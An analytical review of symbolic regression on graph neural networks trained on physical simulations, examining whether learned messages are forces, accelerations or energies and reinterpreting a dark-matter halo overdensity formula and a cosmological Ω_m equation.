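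The notebook contains a shortened run that illustrates how much depends on training time. It trains a bottleneck network on springs for 30 passes through the data, compared with 100 in the paper, and runs symbolic regression for 200 iterations, compared with 7,000. For the second message component, the list of formulas includes

$$e_2 = -1.46\,(\Delta y - 0.69\Delta x)\Big(\frac{1}{r} - 1.00\Big),$$

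which is the correct law, at complexity 12 and with an error of 0.066. PySR instead selected a formula at complexity 21, with an error of 0.028, that contains the logarithm of *r* and the receiver's mass. Its default rule applies the selection score only to formulas whose error is within 1.5 times the lowest on the list, and the correct law fell outside that limit. This network had the right message length from the start, but its messages still differed from the force enough for a more complicated formula to fit them better.

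## Does a message carry a force, an acceleration or an energy?

None of the formulas that match a force law contains the receiver's mass. This is expected for spring and charge forces, but not for gravity, which is proportional to both the receiver's mass *m*₁ and the sender's mass *m*₂. The table compares the sizes of the simulated forces with the formulas that symbolic regression found, leaving out direction and constant factors.

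| Law | Force on receiver | Acceleration of receiver | Recovered message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*r* | *m*₁*m*₂/*r* | *m*₂/*r* | *m*₂/*r* |
| 1/*r*² | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² | *m*₂/*r*² | *m*₂/*r*² |
| Springs | *r* − 1 | (*r* − 1)/*m*₁ | *r* − 1 |
| Charges | *q*₁*q*₂/*r*² | *q*₁*q*₂/(*m*₁*r*²) | *q*₁*q*₂/*r*² |

The messages are therefore accelerations for the two gravity-like laws and forces for springs and charges. The searches had the receiver's mass, *m*₁, as an input, so they could have used it if the messages depended on it. For gravity, *m*₁ cancels, so neither the message function nor the node function needs it. For springs and charges, the node function has to divide by *m*₁, which it can do because the receiver's state includes its mass.

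### Moving a factor from one function to the other

The training data can't determine whether a message should be a force or an acceleration. Take any trained network and any invertible linear transformation *M*(**v**_i) that depends only on the receiver's state, such as multiplication by its mass. Now define two new functions:

$$\tilde\phi^e(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j) = M(\mathbf{v}_i)\,\phi^e(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j), \qquad \tilde\phi^v(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{s}) = \phi^v\big(\mathbf{v}_i,\; M(\mathbf{v}_i)^{-1}\mathbf{s}\big).$$

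All the messages that reach body *i* have the same factor, so it comes out of the sum:

$$\sum_j M(\mathbf{v}_i)\,\phi^e(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j) = M(\mathbf{v}_i)\sum_j \phi^e(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j).$$

The new node function removes the factor, so the prediction does not change. Suppose a receiver of mass 4 gets accelerations of 3 and −1 from two senders. If the messages are accelerations, they add up to 2 and the node function outputs 2. If they are forces, they are 12 and −4, and the node function divides their sum of 8 by 4. The receiver's charge and the position-dependent rotation discussed earlier can also move between the message function and the node function.

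The sender's mass has to be in the message and can't be left to the node function. Suppose a receiver has two senders at a distance of 1, one of mass 1 on its left and one of mass 3 on its right. Under a 1/*r* force, the receiver accelerates to the right by 2. If the two masses swap places, it accelerates to the left by 2. Messages without the sender's mass would be −1 and 1 in both cases, with a sum of 0, so the node function would give the same output for both. This is why the successful gravity formulas always contain *m*₂.

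Tan and colleagues discuss the missing *m*₁ as a limitation of the method. They intended the message function to learn forces and the node function to turn the net force into an acceleration. But they point out that the result is mathematically equivalent if the message function learns accelerations and the node function outputs their sum.

This equivalence explains why both outcomes are possible, but not why the networks learned one or the other. Simplicity is a likely reason. For gravity, force messages would require the message function to multiply by *m*₁ and the node function to divide by it again, and ReLU networks can only approximate these operations. For springs, one of the functions has to divide by *m*₁ whether the messages carry forces or accelerations. The node function does this once per body, whereas the message function would have to do it for every sender, and its errors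 could add up.

The separation isn't always clean. In SymTorch's shortened spring run, the formula that PySR selected for the second message component was

$$e_2 = (\Delta y - 0.686\Delta x)\Big(\frac{1}{r + 0.115} - 0.062\,m_1 + 0.661\Big)\ln r.$$

At a distance of 2, doubling the receiver's mass from 1 to 2 reduces this message by about 6 per cent, whereas it would halve an acceleration. The message is therefore close to a force for receivers of ordinary mass. But it is only about half as large for a receiver of mass 10 as for one of mass 1. About one body in a hundred is that heavy, so the network had few examples to correct the error, although the node function may compensate for it.

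### Which quantity was the "true force"?

The linear test uses the same coefficients for all receivers, and no fixed coefficients can turn a force into an acceleration if the receivers have different masses.

The expected R² is easy to calculate. Let *g* be a component of the acceleration, with an average of zero, and let the force be *f* = *m*₁*g*. If the receiver's mass is independent of *g*, the best coefficient for predicting *g* from *f* is the average of *m*₁ divided by the average of *m*₁², and

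$$R^2 = \frac{\langle m_1\rangle^2}{\langle m_1^2\rangle}.$$

The angle brackets denote averages. If half the receivers had mass 1 and half had mass 4, R² would be 2.5²/8.5, or 0.74. In the 2020 simulations, the logarithm of the mass had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the average mass is √*e* ≈ 1.65 and the average squared mass is *e*² ≈ 7.39. This gives an R² of 1/*e*, or about 0.37. This value is an estimate, because masses and accelerations are not perfectly independent once the bodies start to move.

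Cranmer and colleagues reported an R² of 1.000 for the bottleneck networks trained on the 1/*r* force, in both two and three dimensions. In their 2020 paper, they give the force as −*m*₁*m*₂**r̂**/*r*, where **r̂** is a unit vector along the line between the bodies, but they don't say whether the linear fits used this expression or left out *m*₁. If the fits had included *m*₁, the R² could be 1.000 only if the messages also contained *m*₁, and the published formula for a bottleneck network under this force doesn't contain it. The fits therefore almost certainly used the force per unit of receiver mass, which is an acceleration. Cranmer and colleagues did so explicitly in their 2019 paper, where they called *m*₂**r̂**/*r* the "true force".

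For springs, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion, that the comparison must have used the force itself. The messages are forces, so comparing them with accelerations would also give an R² of about 0.37, because 1/*m*₁ has the same distribution as *m*₁. But the reported values for the bottleneck networks are 1.000 and 0.995.

The "true force" thus seems to mean an acceleration for gravity and a force for springs. The messages match a physical vector very closely in both cases, but anyone repeating the test has to choose the right vector for each law. SymTorch's notebook could mislead them, because it lists the gravity-like forces with *m*₁*m*₂ and describes a linear fit between messages and "true forces". Its demonstration uses springs, for which the listed force is the right choice, but fitting gravity messages to the listed force would make a successful network look like a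 failure. Fitting each message to both the force and the acceleration would avoid this, as would fitting receivers of similar mass separately.

Multiplying the acceleration *m*₂/*r*² by the receiver's mass gives Newton's force, *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². This step comes from the second law of motion, not from the accelerations in the training data, although a researcher can build Newton's laws into the network, as in the work on the solar system.

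### A network whose messages are energies

An ordinary graph network could not use energies as its messages. Suppose a receiver has two equal senders at a distance of 1. If they are on opposite sides, their pulls cancel, and if they are close together on the same side, their pulls add. The energies of the two pairs are the same in both arrangements, so the node function cannot compute the direction of the receiver's acceleration from their sum. The force depends on how the energy changes as the receiver moves.

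Cranmer and colleagues therefore built a different kind of network in 2020, the flattened Hamiltonian graph network, or FlatHGN. A Hamiltonian *H* is the total energy of a system, written as a function of the positions *q* and momenta *p* of its bodies. Hamilton's equations derive the motion from it:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

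For a single body with energy *p*²/2*m* + *U*(*q*), the left equation gives the velocity, *p*/*m*, and the right equation gives the force, the negative slope of the potential energy *U*.

An earlier design, the Hamiltonian graph network, adds up long encodings of the nodes and uses a further neural network to convert the total into an energy. These encodings need not have any physical meaning. Cranmer and colleagues "flattened" the design by making the total energy a plain sum of single numbers:

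$$H = \sum_i H_{\text{self}}(\mathbf{v}_i) + \sum_k H_{\text{pair}}(\mathbf{v}_{r_k}, \mathbf{v}_{s_k}).$$

One small neural network computes *H*_self for each body and another computes *H*_pair for each ordered pair. The pair energy takes the place of the message, and its length is always one, whatever the number of spatial dimensions. For gravity, with the gravitational constant set to 1, the correct energies for a body of mass *m* and for a pair of bodies at a distance *r* are

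$$H_{\text{self}} = \frac{p^2}{2m}, \qquad H_{\text{pair}} = -\frac{m_1m_2}{2r}.$$

The pair energy is half the usual −*m*₁*m*₂/*r* because the sum counts each pair of bodies twice, once in each order.

The program differentiates the network's energy to predict the motion. For example, two charges of +1 at positions 0 and 2 on a line have an energy of 1/*r* = 0.5. Moving the charge at 0 to −0.01 lowers the energy to 0.4975, a drop of 0.0025 over a distance of 0.01. The force on that charge is therefore about 0.25 in the negative direction, which agrees with the law 1/*r*².

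In this design, a message can no longer be multiplied by the receiver's mass without changing the predictions. Dividing the gravitational pair energy by *m*₁ would change the forces on both bodies, and there is no later node function to undo the change. If the momenta are the usual products of mass and velocity, the pair energy for gravity must contain *m*₁*m*₂.

Energies are ambiguous in other ways, because different pair energies can add up to the same total. The network could move a body's kinetic energy from *H*_self to the pairs that include the body. Cranmer and colleagues penalised *H*_pair during training to discourage this. The pair energy may also contain terms that change sign when the two bodies swap roles, such as (*m*₁ − *m*₂)*r*. These terms cancel because the sum includes both orders, so they don't affect the motion, but they would appear in a formula fitted to *H*_pair.

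### The formula for charges

Symbolic regression on the pair energy of a network trained on charges gave

$$H_{\text{pair}} = \frac{0.0019\,q_1q_2}{r} - 0.0112 - 0.00143\,q_1 - 0.00112\,q_1q_2.$$

Only the first term depends on position, and it has the correct form. The charges never change during a simulation, so the derivatives of the other terms with respect to position and momentum are zero. Replacing those terms with any other function of the charges and masses would not change the network's predictions.

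The offset is large. For two positive charges it is −0.0112 − 0.00143 − 0.00112, or about −0.0138, while the physical term at a distance of 1 is 0.0019. For two negative charges the offset is −0.0109. Part of it just changes the distance at which the energy is zero. The terms containing *q*₁*q*₂ combine to 0.0019*q*₁*q*₂(1/*r* − 0.59), which is zero at a distance of about 1.7 instead of at infinity.

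A linear fit between the learned and the true pair energy is an unreliable test because it has only one constant, while the offset differs between combinations of charges. Cranmer and colleagues therefore relied on symbolic regression. One could also differentiate the learned energy with respect to position and compare the result with the force, since differentiating removes every term that depends only on charges and masses.

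A pair energy is also an easier target for symbolic regression than a force. Its physical term has a complexity of 7, compared with 17 for a message component that contains both Δ*x* and Δ*y*. However, the offset raises the complexity of the energy formula to 19, which cancels this advantage. Most of that complexity comes from terms that have no effect on the motion.

Cranmer and colleagues report extracting potential energies for all their problems and getting the same kinetic energy expression from the per-body term each time. However, they print only the charge formula, and their table of successes and failures does not include the FlatHGN, so the evidence for the other energy formulas is much weaker than for the force formulas.

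### Does predicting energies improve accuracy?

On 5 of the 12 datasets, the FlatHGN has the lowest error of the five kinds of network in the 2020 paper. The table compares it with the L1 network, which was usually the most accurate of the other four.

| System | L1, 2D | FlatHGN, 2D | L1, 3D | FlatHGN, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | 52 | 55 | 0.94 | 3.5 |
| 1/*r* | 0.079 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.017 |
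| 1/*r*² | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Springs | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Damped springs | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Discontinuous | 0.044 | 0.075 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The FlatHGN and the L1 network have very different errors on some datasets, although Cranmer and colleagues describe the two as comparable across all datasets. In three dimensions, the FlatHGN's error is a ninth of the L1 network's for springs but nearly four times as large for charges.

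The poor result for charges may be related to the formula's coefficient. The simulator's energy for a pair of charges is *q*₁*q*₂/*r*, and the FlatHGN counts each pair twice, so the coefficient should be 0.5. The recovered value, 0.0019, is about 260 times smaller. Cranmer and colleagues accept any constant here, but the constant matters in Hamilton's equations because halving the pair energy halves every force. A different unit of time in the training data could explain the discrepancy. Otherwise, the network was predicting forces that were far too weak. Its error in three dimensions, 3.5, is closer to the KL network's 4.2 than to the L1 network's 0.94, which fits this second explanation. However, the paper does not specify whether the formula comes from the two- or the three-dimensional simulation, so the errors don't establish which explanation is correct.

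The FlatHGN does better than expected on the damped springs, with an error only about 17 per cent higher than the L1 network's. Hamilton's equations conserve the total energy if *H* doesn't change with time, whereas damping steadily removes energy, so the FlatHGN should do badly. One possible reason it doesn't is that training compares only accelerations. A per-body energy proportional to *q* times *p* contributes a drag force proportional to −*p*. It also makes the equation for the velocity wrong, but a loss based on accelerations would not penalize that error. The network could therefore imitate damping with an "energy" that is not the physical energy of the system.

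### Pair energies in a liquid

Later researchers applied symbolic regression to Hamiltonian graph networks on harder systems. Bishnoi, Bhattoo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Symbolic Laws Directly from Trajectories with Hamiltonian Graph Neural Networks*, trained such networks on springs, pendulums, gravitating bodies and a binary Lennard-Jones liquid, a standard model of a mixture of two kinds of atom. The energy of a pair of atoms in this model is

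$$V(r) = 4\varepsilon\left[\Big(\frac{\sigma}{r}\Big)^{12} - \Big(\frac{\sigma}{r}\Big)^{6}\right].$$

The constant σ is the distance at which the energy is zero, and ε is the depth of the energy's lowest point, which is at a distance of about 1.12σ. Atoms closer than 1.12σ repel each other, and atoms further apart attract. A mixture of atoms A and B has three kinds of pair (AA, AB and BB), each with its own ε and σ.

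This is a demanding test for symbolic regression because the size of the energy varies so much with distance. It is about 6.6ε at 0.9σ but only −0.06ε at 2σ. A formula can have a low average error by fitting the steep repulsion and still get the weak attraction wrong. Bishnoi and colleagues nevertheless recovered the energy equations, including those for the liquid.

They also trained separate networks on springs and on pendulums, then used them together to predict a system that contained both. Energies are easy to combine this way because the energy of the whole system is the sum of the energies of its parts. But the sum has to include every interaction, and pair energies alone can't describe materials whose energy depends on the arrangement of three atoms at once.

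## What does the method find in dark-matter simulations, where no formula is known?

In the force and energy experiments, Cranmer and colleagues could check each formula against the law in the simulator. They also applied the method to a problem with no known exact formula, which was to predict how much matter surrounds a dark-matter halo from the halos near it. They obtained a short formula that fits better than one they had designed by hand. However, its constants suggest that it partly restates their definition of the quantity being predicted.

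### The task

Dark matter makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe, and gravity gathers it into clumps called halos. Cranmer and colleagues used the final snapshot of one simulation from Quijote, a public collection of cosmological simulations. The snapshot represents the present day and contains 215,854 halos, each with a mass, position and velocity.

The network had to predict the overdensity at the centre of each halo,

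$$\delta = \frac{\rho - \langle\rho\rangle}{\langle\rho\rangle},$$

where ρ is the local density of matter, smoothed by averaging over the surroundings, and ⟨ρ⟩ is the average density of the simulation. An overdensity of 0 means average density, 1 means twice the average, and −1 means empty space. The best single guess for all the halos is 0.415, because halos form where matter is already dense.

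The researchers linked all halos within 50 distance units of each other, with a unit of roughly 3 million light years. This gave 30,437,218 directed links, or 141 per halo. (They report an average of 71 neighbours, which seems to count each pair only once.)

The network predicts one number per halo from one snapshot. It does not simulate the halos' motion, although they have velocities, so there are no forces to compare with the messages. The right message length was also unknown, so the researchers started with 100 components and used an L1 penalty.

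Because only one component stayed active, the prediction depended only on the halo's own properties and a single sum over its neighbours. The researchers fitted one formula to the message function, using random pairs of halos, and another to the node function, using random halos and their summed messages. They then combined the two formulas and refitted the constants to the simulation data.

### The formulas

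With the fitted constants filled in, the formula is

$$\hat\delta_i = -0.156 + \frac{e_i}{3.80 + 0.0809\,M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{0.438 + M_j}{7.06 + (15.5\,r_{ij})^{20.3}}.$$

*M_i* is the mass of the halo in question, *M_j* is the mass of a neighbour, and *r_ij* is the distance between them. The researchers repeated the whole procedure without the masses and obtained a similar formula, with velocities **v** in their place:

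$$\hat\delta_i = -0.199 + \frac{e_i}{1.31 + 0.027\,e_i|\mathbf{v}_i|}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1.54 + |\mathbf{v}_i - \mathbf{v}_j|}{50.165 + (18.94\,r_{ij})^{13.21}}.$$

They compared both with a formula of their own design, which adds up the masses of all neighbours within 20 distance units:

$$\hat\delta_i = -0.0376 + (0.0529 + 0.000927\,M_i)\sum_{r_{ij}<20} M_j.$$

| Formula | Mean absolute error |
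|---|---|
| The same value for every halo | 0.421 |
| Designed by hand | 0.121 |
| Extracted from the network, without mass | 0.120 |
| Extracted from the network, with mass | 0.0882 |

The extracted formula that uses mass has an error 27 per cent lower than the hand-designed formula. The extracted formula without mass does about as well as the hand-designed one, which uses mass.

### A cut-off in disguise

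With an exponent of 20.3, distance has almost no effect while 15.5*r* is below 1, because the power is tiny and the denominator stays near 7.06. When 15.5*r* is not far above 1, the power is already enormous and the neighbour contributes almost nothing. Cranmer and colleagues explain the distance term differently, saying that closer halos should have more influence, so the summed function "scales inversely with distance".

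A neighbour's weight falls to half its full value where the power equals the constant beside it. This happens at a distance of

$$r_{1/2} = \frac{C_5^{1/C_7}}{C_6},$$

where *C*₅, *C*₆ and *C*₇ are the constant in the denominator, the factor on the distance and the exponent. With mass, this gives 7.06^(1/20.3)/15.5 = 0.071. Without mass, it gives 50.165^(1/13.21)/18.94, which is also 0.071. The three constants differ between the formulas, but they combine to give the same distance. The table shows how sharply the weights drop around it.

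| Distance as a multiple of *r*₁/₂ | Weight, with mass | Weight, without mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 | 0.989 | 0.950 |
| 0.9 | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.1 | 0.126 | 0.221 |
| 1.2 | 0.024 | 0.083 |
| 1.5 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |

The formula therefore adds up the neighbours inside a sphere with a slightly blurred edge. Within most of that sphere, a neighbour's distance makes almost no difference.

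### Is the cut-off the smoothing radius?

The value 0.071 can't be in the same distance units as the links, because that distance would be smaller than a single large halo, and the sum would be practically zero everywhere. The researchers must have rescaled the positions, but the paper does not give the scale.

Researchers often divide each input to a neural network by its standard deviation. The Quijote simulations fill a cube 1,000 units wide, and coordinates spread evenly over that width have a standard deviation of 1,000/√12, or about 289. If the researchers rescaled the positions this way, the cut-off is at 0.071 × 289 = 20.5 units.

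That is very close to 20, the radius in the hand-designed formula. Cranmer and colleagues write, when introducing that formula, that they "decide to use 20 as the smoothing radius". They don't separately state the radius they used to smooth the overdensity, but it was presumably the same.

The other constants make a much larger cut-off unlikely. In the formula without mass, a neighbour well inside the cut-off adds at least 1.54/50.165, or 0.031, to the sum, because a relative speed can't be negative. For the formula to give a typical halo's overdensity of 0.415, the sum must be about 0.8, so at most about 26 neighbours can be inside the cut-off. A sphere with a radius of 50 units contains 141 on average. If halos were evenly spread, 26 of them would fill a sphere with a radius of about 28 units, and because they cluster, the radius should be smaller. This also rules out the simplest alternative,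 that the researchers measured positions as fractions of the cube's width. That would put the cut-off at 71 units, beyond the longest link.

If the smoothing radius is indeed 20, part of the formula follows from the definition of its target. Averaging the density over a sphere of radius 20 means adding up the matter inside it and dividing by the volume, so a formula that adds up halos inside almost the same sphere will predict the result well. The formula's sharp edge also suggests that the researchers averaged over a sphere rather than using a bell-shaped weight. A bell-shaped weight that fell to half at the same distance would still be 0.37 at 1.2 times that distance, while the formula gives 0.024.

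The result is still a success for the method. The network had links of up to 50 units and no information about the smoothing radius, yet the search found a cut-off near 20 both with and without masses. But the researchers had put all or part of the answer into the data themselves, much as in the force experiments, so the cut-off is not evidence of a physical scale at which halos stop influencing each other.

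A simple test would be to repeat the whole procedure with the density smoothed over 10 units, then over 30. If the cut-off moved with the smoothing radius, it would come from how the density is defined. Jespersen recommends training graph networks with a range of linking lengths and looking at the whole curve of errors, which suggests a second test. Here the error should stay nearly flat as the links shrink from 50 units to a little over 20, then rise.

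### What is left once the cut-off is explained?

The sphere explains only part of the formula. The overdensity includes all the matter, but in a simulation like this most of the matter lies outside the halos massive enough to be in the catalogue. The formula therefore has to estimate the total from the matter in those halos.

The constant 0.438 probably helps with this. Because the formula adds it for every neighbour, the sum depends on the number of neighbours as well as their mass. For a halo with a mass of 1 in the fit's units and all its neighbours well inside the cut-off, the hand-designed formula predicts 0.50 whether the halo has one neighbour of mass 10 or ten neighbours of mass 1. The extracted formula predicts 0.22 with one neighbour and 0.37 with ten. The higher prediction for ten neighbours makes sense if a region with many halos also contains more uncatalogued matter.

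Unlike the constant offsets in the force formulas, this constant carries information, because the number of neighbours varies from halo to halo.

The halo's own mass, *M_i*, is harder to interpret. Cranmer and colleagues write that the formula captures the well-known tendency of massive halos to lie in dense regions. But *M_i* is in the denominator, so for a given set of neighbours the formula predicts a lower overdensity for a more massive halo. For a typical halo, raising *M_i* from 1 to 10 lowers the prediction from 0.42 to 0.32, whereas in the hand-designed formula it raises the prediction from 0.42 to 0.49. If the extracted formula reflects the known tendency, it must do so through the neighbours, because massive halos tend to have more of them.

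The researchers suggest that in the formula without mass, relative speed stands in for mass, since a massive halo accelerates its surroundings more strongly. This is plausible, but the constant 1.54 again has the effect of counting neighbours, and the paper gives no error for a formula that only counts them, so it is unclear how much the speeds contribute. The speeds would also be hard to use with real observations, although the researchers had velocity measurements in mind. Astronomers usually measure only a galaxy's velocity towards or away from Earth, and |**v**_i − **v**_j| needs all three components.

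### How fair is the comparison?

The extracted formula has seven constants and the hand-designed one has three. One of the seven is redundant, because the node formula can undo any rescaling of *e_i*. The other three extra constants can hardly cause overfitting with more than 200,000 halos, so the difference is not a serious problem.

The choice of the hand-designed formula matters more. Cranmer and colleagues call it surprising that their method beat a formula "hand-designed by scientists", but the scientists were themselves, drawing on ideas from a 1988 study of halo formation. It was not an established formula that cosmologists had refined over the years. It also had no way of counting neighbours. A better comparison would add one constant to it:

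$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + (C_2 + C_3M_i)\sum_{r_{ij}<20}(C_4 + M_j).$$

If this had an error close to 0.088, counting the neighbours would explain nearly all of the improvement. Jespersen recommends a similar check for graph networks in general, requiring them first to beat an ordinary neural network given hand-built summaries. Here, the summaries would be the halo's own mass and the number and total mass of the other halos within 20 units.

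One reviewer of the paper by Cranmer and colleagues called the dark-matter case "very promising". Another said they lacked the expertise to evaluate the new formula. A third could not follow the table of formulas and mistakenly called the subject dark energy.

### The halos left out of training

Cranmer and colleagues claim that the formula generalises better than the network it came from. To test this, they left out the 20 per cent of halos with an overdensity above 1 and repeated the procedure on the rest. The search returned a formula of the same form, and its refitted constants were nearly the same. The exponent was 21.3 instead of 20.3, and the half-value distance was again 0.071.

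| | Error on training halos | Error on withheld halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network's error was 22 per cent lower than the formula's on the training halos. The network's error more than doubled on the withheld halos, while the formula's rose by only 10 per cent. The withheld halos have larger overdensities, so the formula's error was probably a smaller fraction of the true value there than in training.

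If the formula mostly adds up the matter in the smoothing sphere, this result is less surprising. Overdensity is defined the same way in dense and sparse regions, so a formula that approximates the definition should work in both. The test therefore doesn't show that a short formula will extrapolate well when its form isn't connected to the definition of the target.

Withholding the halos with an overdensity above 1 may also have put the network at a disadvantage. Suppose that, among halos with similar neighbours, the overdensity averages 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Leaving out every halo above 1 removes most of them, and the rest average about 0.95. A flexible network can fit these unrepresentative halos closely, so it learns that the overdensity levels off as it approaches 1, and it may carry that pattern into denser regions. The formula has the same problem, but it uses one set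 of constants for the whole range, so the halos near the limit influence it less.

Some of the network's extra error could also be ordinary overfitting. The published results do not include the error on unseen halos with overdensities below 1, which would separate the effect of new data from that of denser surroundings. Choosing such halos at random wouldn't be enough, because neighbouring halos have nearly the same surroundings. If two halos are 5 units apart, the spheres of radius 20 units around them share 81 per cent of their volume. Jespersen recommends splitting the data by simulation or, when only one is available, into regions separated by wide buffers.

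Quijote contains thousands of other simulations, many with different cosmological parameters, and applying the formula to them would be a much stronger test. The formula's constants would probably have to change, because overdensity is measured relative to the average density of the simulation. The same halos in the same sphere would give a different overdensity if that average were different.

### What astrophysicists have done with the formula

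Cranmer and colleagues planned to interpret the formula in detail in a later astrophysics study, but such a study is hard to find. In a survey of graph networks in astrophysics, Jespersen cites the 2020 paper for its force laws but does not discuss the halo formula.

One reason may be that people who work with simulations rarely need to predict the overdensity, because they can measure it directly. They use it to predict other things. *Modeling assembly bias with machine learning and symbolic regression* (2020), for example, takes the overdensity as an input to formulas for the mass of hydrogen gas in a halo. In *Modeling the galaxy-halo connection with machine learning* (2021), symbolic regression produced a correction to the expected number of central galaxies in a halo:

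$$N_{\text{cen}} = N_0\left[1 + B\,(\delta' - \overline{\delta'})(1 - N_0)\right].$$

*N*₀ is the number expected from the halo's mass alone, *B* is a fitted constant, δ′ is the logarithm of 1 plus the overdensity, and δ̄′ is the average of δ′. If *N*₀ is 0.5 and the surroundings are dense enough to make *B*(δ′ − δ̄′) equal to 0.2, the expected number rises to 0.55. If *N*₀ is already 1, the surroundings make no difference. Because this formula relates two separately defined quantities, a good fit is more informative about galaxies than a formula for overdensity is about halos.

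Both papers also report expressions that fit the simulations better than the ones they present. In the galaxy study, the better-fitting expressions were much more complicated and prone to overfitting. The hydrogen study describes its formulas as not unique, probably because the densities measured over different distances are correlated. The 2020 halo formula may not be unique either. Many functions can approximate a sphere with a blurred edge, so the power in the denominator may have no significance.

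Later work has also examined how far a galaxy's relevant surroundings extend. *Predicting dark matter halo masses from simulated galaxy images and environments* (2024) measures environment by counting the galaxies within 3 megaparsecs, or about 10 million light years. This count is a sum with a sharp cut-off, like the one in the 2020 formula, but it weights the galaxies equally. The researchers chose the distance because earlier work had found it the most informative. They predicted the mass of the halo, which isn't defined by a sphere of that size.

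*How the Galaxy–Halo Connection Depends on Large-Scale Environment* (2024) compares graph networks with models that receive only summaries such as the overdensity. According to Jespersen, the networks predicted the mass of a galaxy's stars better than those models, and their error was still falling when the links reached 10 megaparsecs, the longest distance tested. A single total over one sphere therefore leaves out information that is useful for predicting this mass.

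The general approach has been more influential than the halo formula. *A Simple Analytic Distribution Function for Cosmological Dark Matter Haloes* (2026) presents a formula, found with PySR, for how the dark matter in a halo is distributed over positions and velocities. *A universal equation to predict Ωm from halo and galaxy catalogues* (2023) follows the 2020 procedure more closely by training a graph network with short messages and replacing each of its parts with an equation.

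## Can equations replace a whole network that infers the matter density of the universe?

Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023), in *A Universal Equation to Predict Ωm from Halo and Galaxy Catalogs*, trained a graph network to estimate Ω_m, the share of a simulated universe's energy density that is matter, from the positions and speeds of its dark-matter halos. They then replaced every function in the network with a formula, which raised the average error from about 6 per cent to about 7 per cent. In the force experiments, researchers could compare a message with a known force, but no theory gives the right message for this task. The main evidence for the formulas is therefore that they also work on simulations from other programs.

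### Shrinking the network

Shao and colleagues used 1,000 simulations run with the program Gadget, with values of Ω_m between 0.1 and 0.5, and set aside a fifth for validation and testing. Each simulation fills a cube 25 Mpc/h wide, or about 120 million light years. (Mpc stands for megaparsec, and *h* is a measure of the universe's expansion rate, about 0.7.) Always guessing an Ω_m of 0.3 would give an average error of about 44 per cent.

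*Robust field-level inference of cosmological parameters with dark matter halos* (Shao, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, 2022) had already reached an error of about 6 per cent with a larger network, which computed the sum, the average and the maximum of the messages at each halo. Every number that a network passes on needs its own formula, so in 2023 the researchers kept only the sum. They also limited the network to one round of messages, with two numbers per message and two per halo. The error rose only slightly, from 5.6 to 6.4 per cent.

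The network links halos less than 1.35 Mpc/h (about 6 million light years) apart. An optimisation program chose this distance, along with two training settings, by running 100 trials and keeping the most accurate network.

In the force experiments, the node function gave the final prediction. Here it gives two numbers for each halo, *h*₁ and *h*₂. The network sums each over all halos, and a third function turns the two totals into an estimate of Ω_m and its uncertainty.

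### Fitting the parts separately

The researchers ran PySR on each part of the trained network. For the message function, they drew ten random pairs of halos from each training catalogue, about 80,000 in all. For the node function, they drew ten halos per catalogue and used each halo's speed and its two summed messages as inputs. For the final function, they used the two totals from every catalogue. They did not look for a formula for the uncertainty.

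PySR fitted the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ more accurately than *h*₂ alone, so the researchers fitted the sum and subtracted *h*₁ to get *h*₂. As with force messages, the choice of components is probably somewhat arbitrary, so a combination of the two can have a simpler formula than either one.

Errors in the separately fitted formulas did not build up when the formulas were combined. Replacing only the second message component gave a root-mean-square error of 0.04, while replacing every part gave 0.026, so some of the errors seem to cancel.

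The researchers also edited the two message formulas by hand. PySR's formula for the second component was

$$e_2 = |1.53(u_i - 1.06u_j) + 0.45| + 1.93(u_i - 1.02u_j) + 0.55,$$

where *u_i* is the rescaled speed of the receiving halo and *u_j* that of its neighbour. The two speeds have almost equal and opposite coefficients, so the researchers rewrote both formulas to depend only on the difference *u_i* − *u_j*. They wanted to treat a halo and its neighbour alike. The edit lowered the average error from 7.1 to 6.7 per cent. They had also tried giving PySR sums and differences of speeds as inputs, but it then struggled to find accurate formulas.

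### The five equations

The rescaled speed is *u* = (speed − 189 km/s)/*s*, where 189 km/s is the average speed of the training halos and *s* is their standard deviation, 129 km/s. The messages are

$$e_1 = 1.32\,|u_i - u_j + 0.21| + 0.12(u_i - u_j) - 0.12(\gamma_{ij} + \beta_{ij} - 1.73),$$

$$e_2 = |1.62(u_i - u_j) + 0.45| + 1.98(u_i - u_j) + 0.55.$$

Here γ is the distance between the two halos divided by 1.35 Mpc/h. β is the cosine of the angle between the line joining them and the line from the centre of the catalogue to the receiving halo.

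With *E*₁ and *E*₂ for the sums of the messages at a halo, the node formulas are

$$h_1 = 1.21^{u_i} \cdot 0.77^{\,3.29E_1 + E_2} + 0.12,$$

$$h_1 + h_2 = 0.78 - \sqrt{\ln\left(0.16^{\,E_1 + E_2 - 0.41u_i - 1.05} + 1.45\right)}.$$

With *H*₁ and *H*₂ for the totals over all halos, the final formula is

$$\frac{\Omega_m - 0.1}{0.4} = 0.0004\,\big(-5.5H_2 + 2.21H_1 + |0.96H_2 + 0.82H_1|\big) - 0.103.$$

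The left side is Ω_m rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the range in the training data.

The first message component mostly measures how much the two halos' speeds differ, whichever is faster. The second depends strongly on which is faster. A neighbour 129 km/s slower than the receiving halo adds 4.60 to *E*₂, one with the same speed adds 1.00, and one 129 km/s faster subtracts 0.26.

The formula for *e*₂ equals 3.60(*u_i* − *u_j*) + 1.00 when that expression is positive and exactly a tenth of it when it is negative. This is the shape of a leaky ReLU, a standard component of neural networks. If the network contains leaky ReLUs, PySR may have recovered part of the network's architecture instead of a fact about halos.

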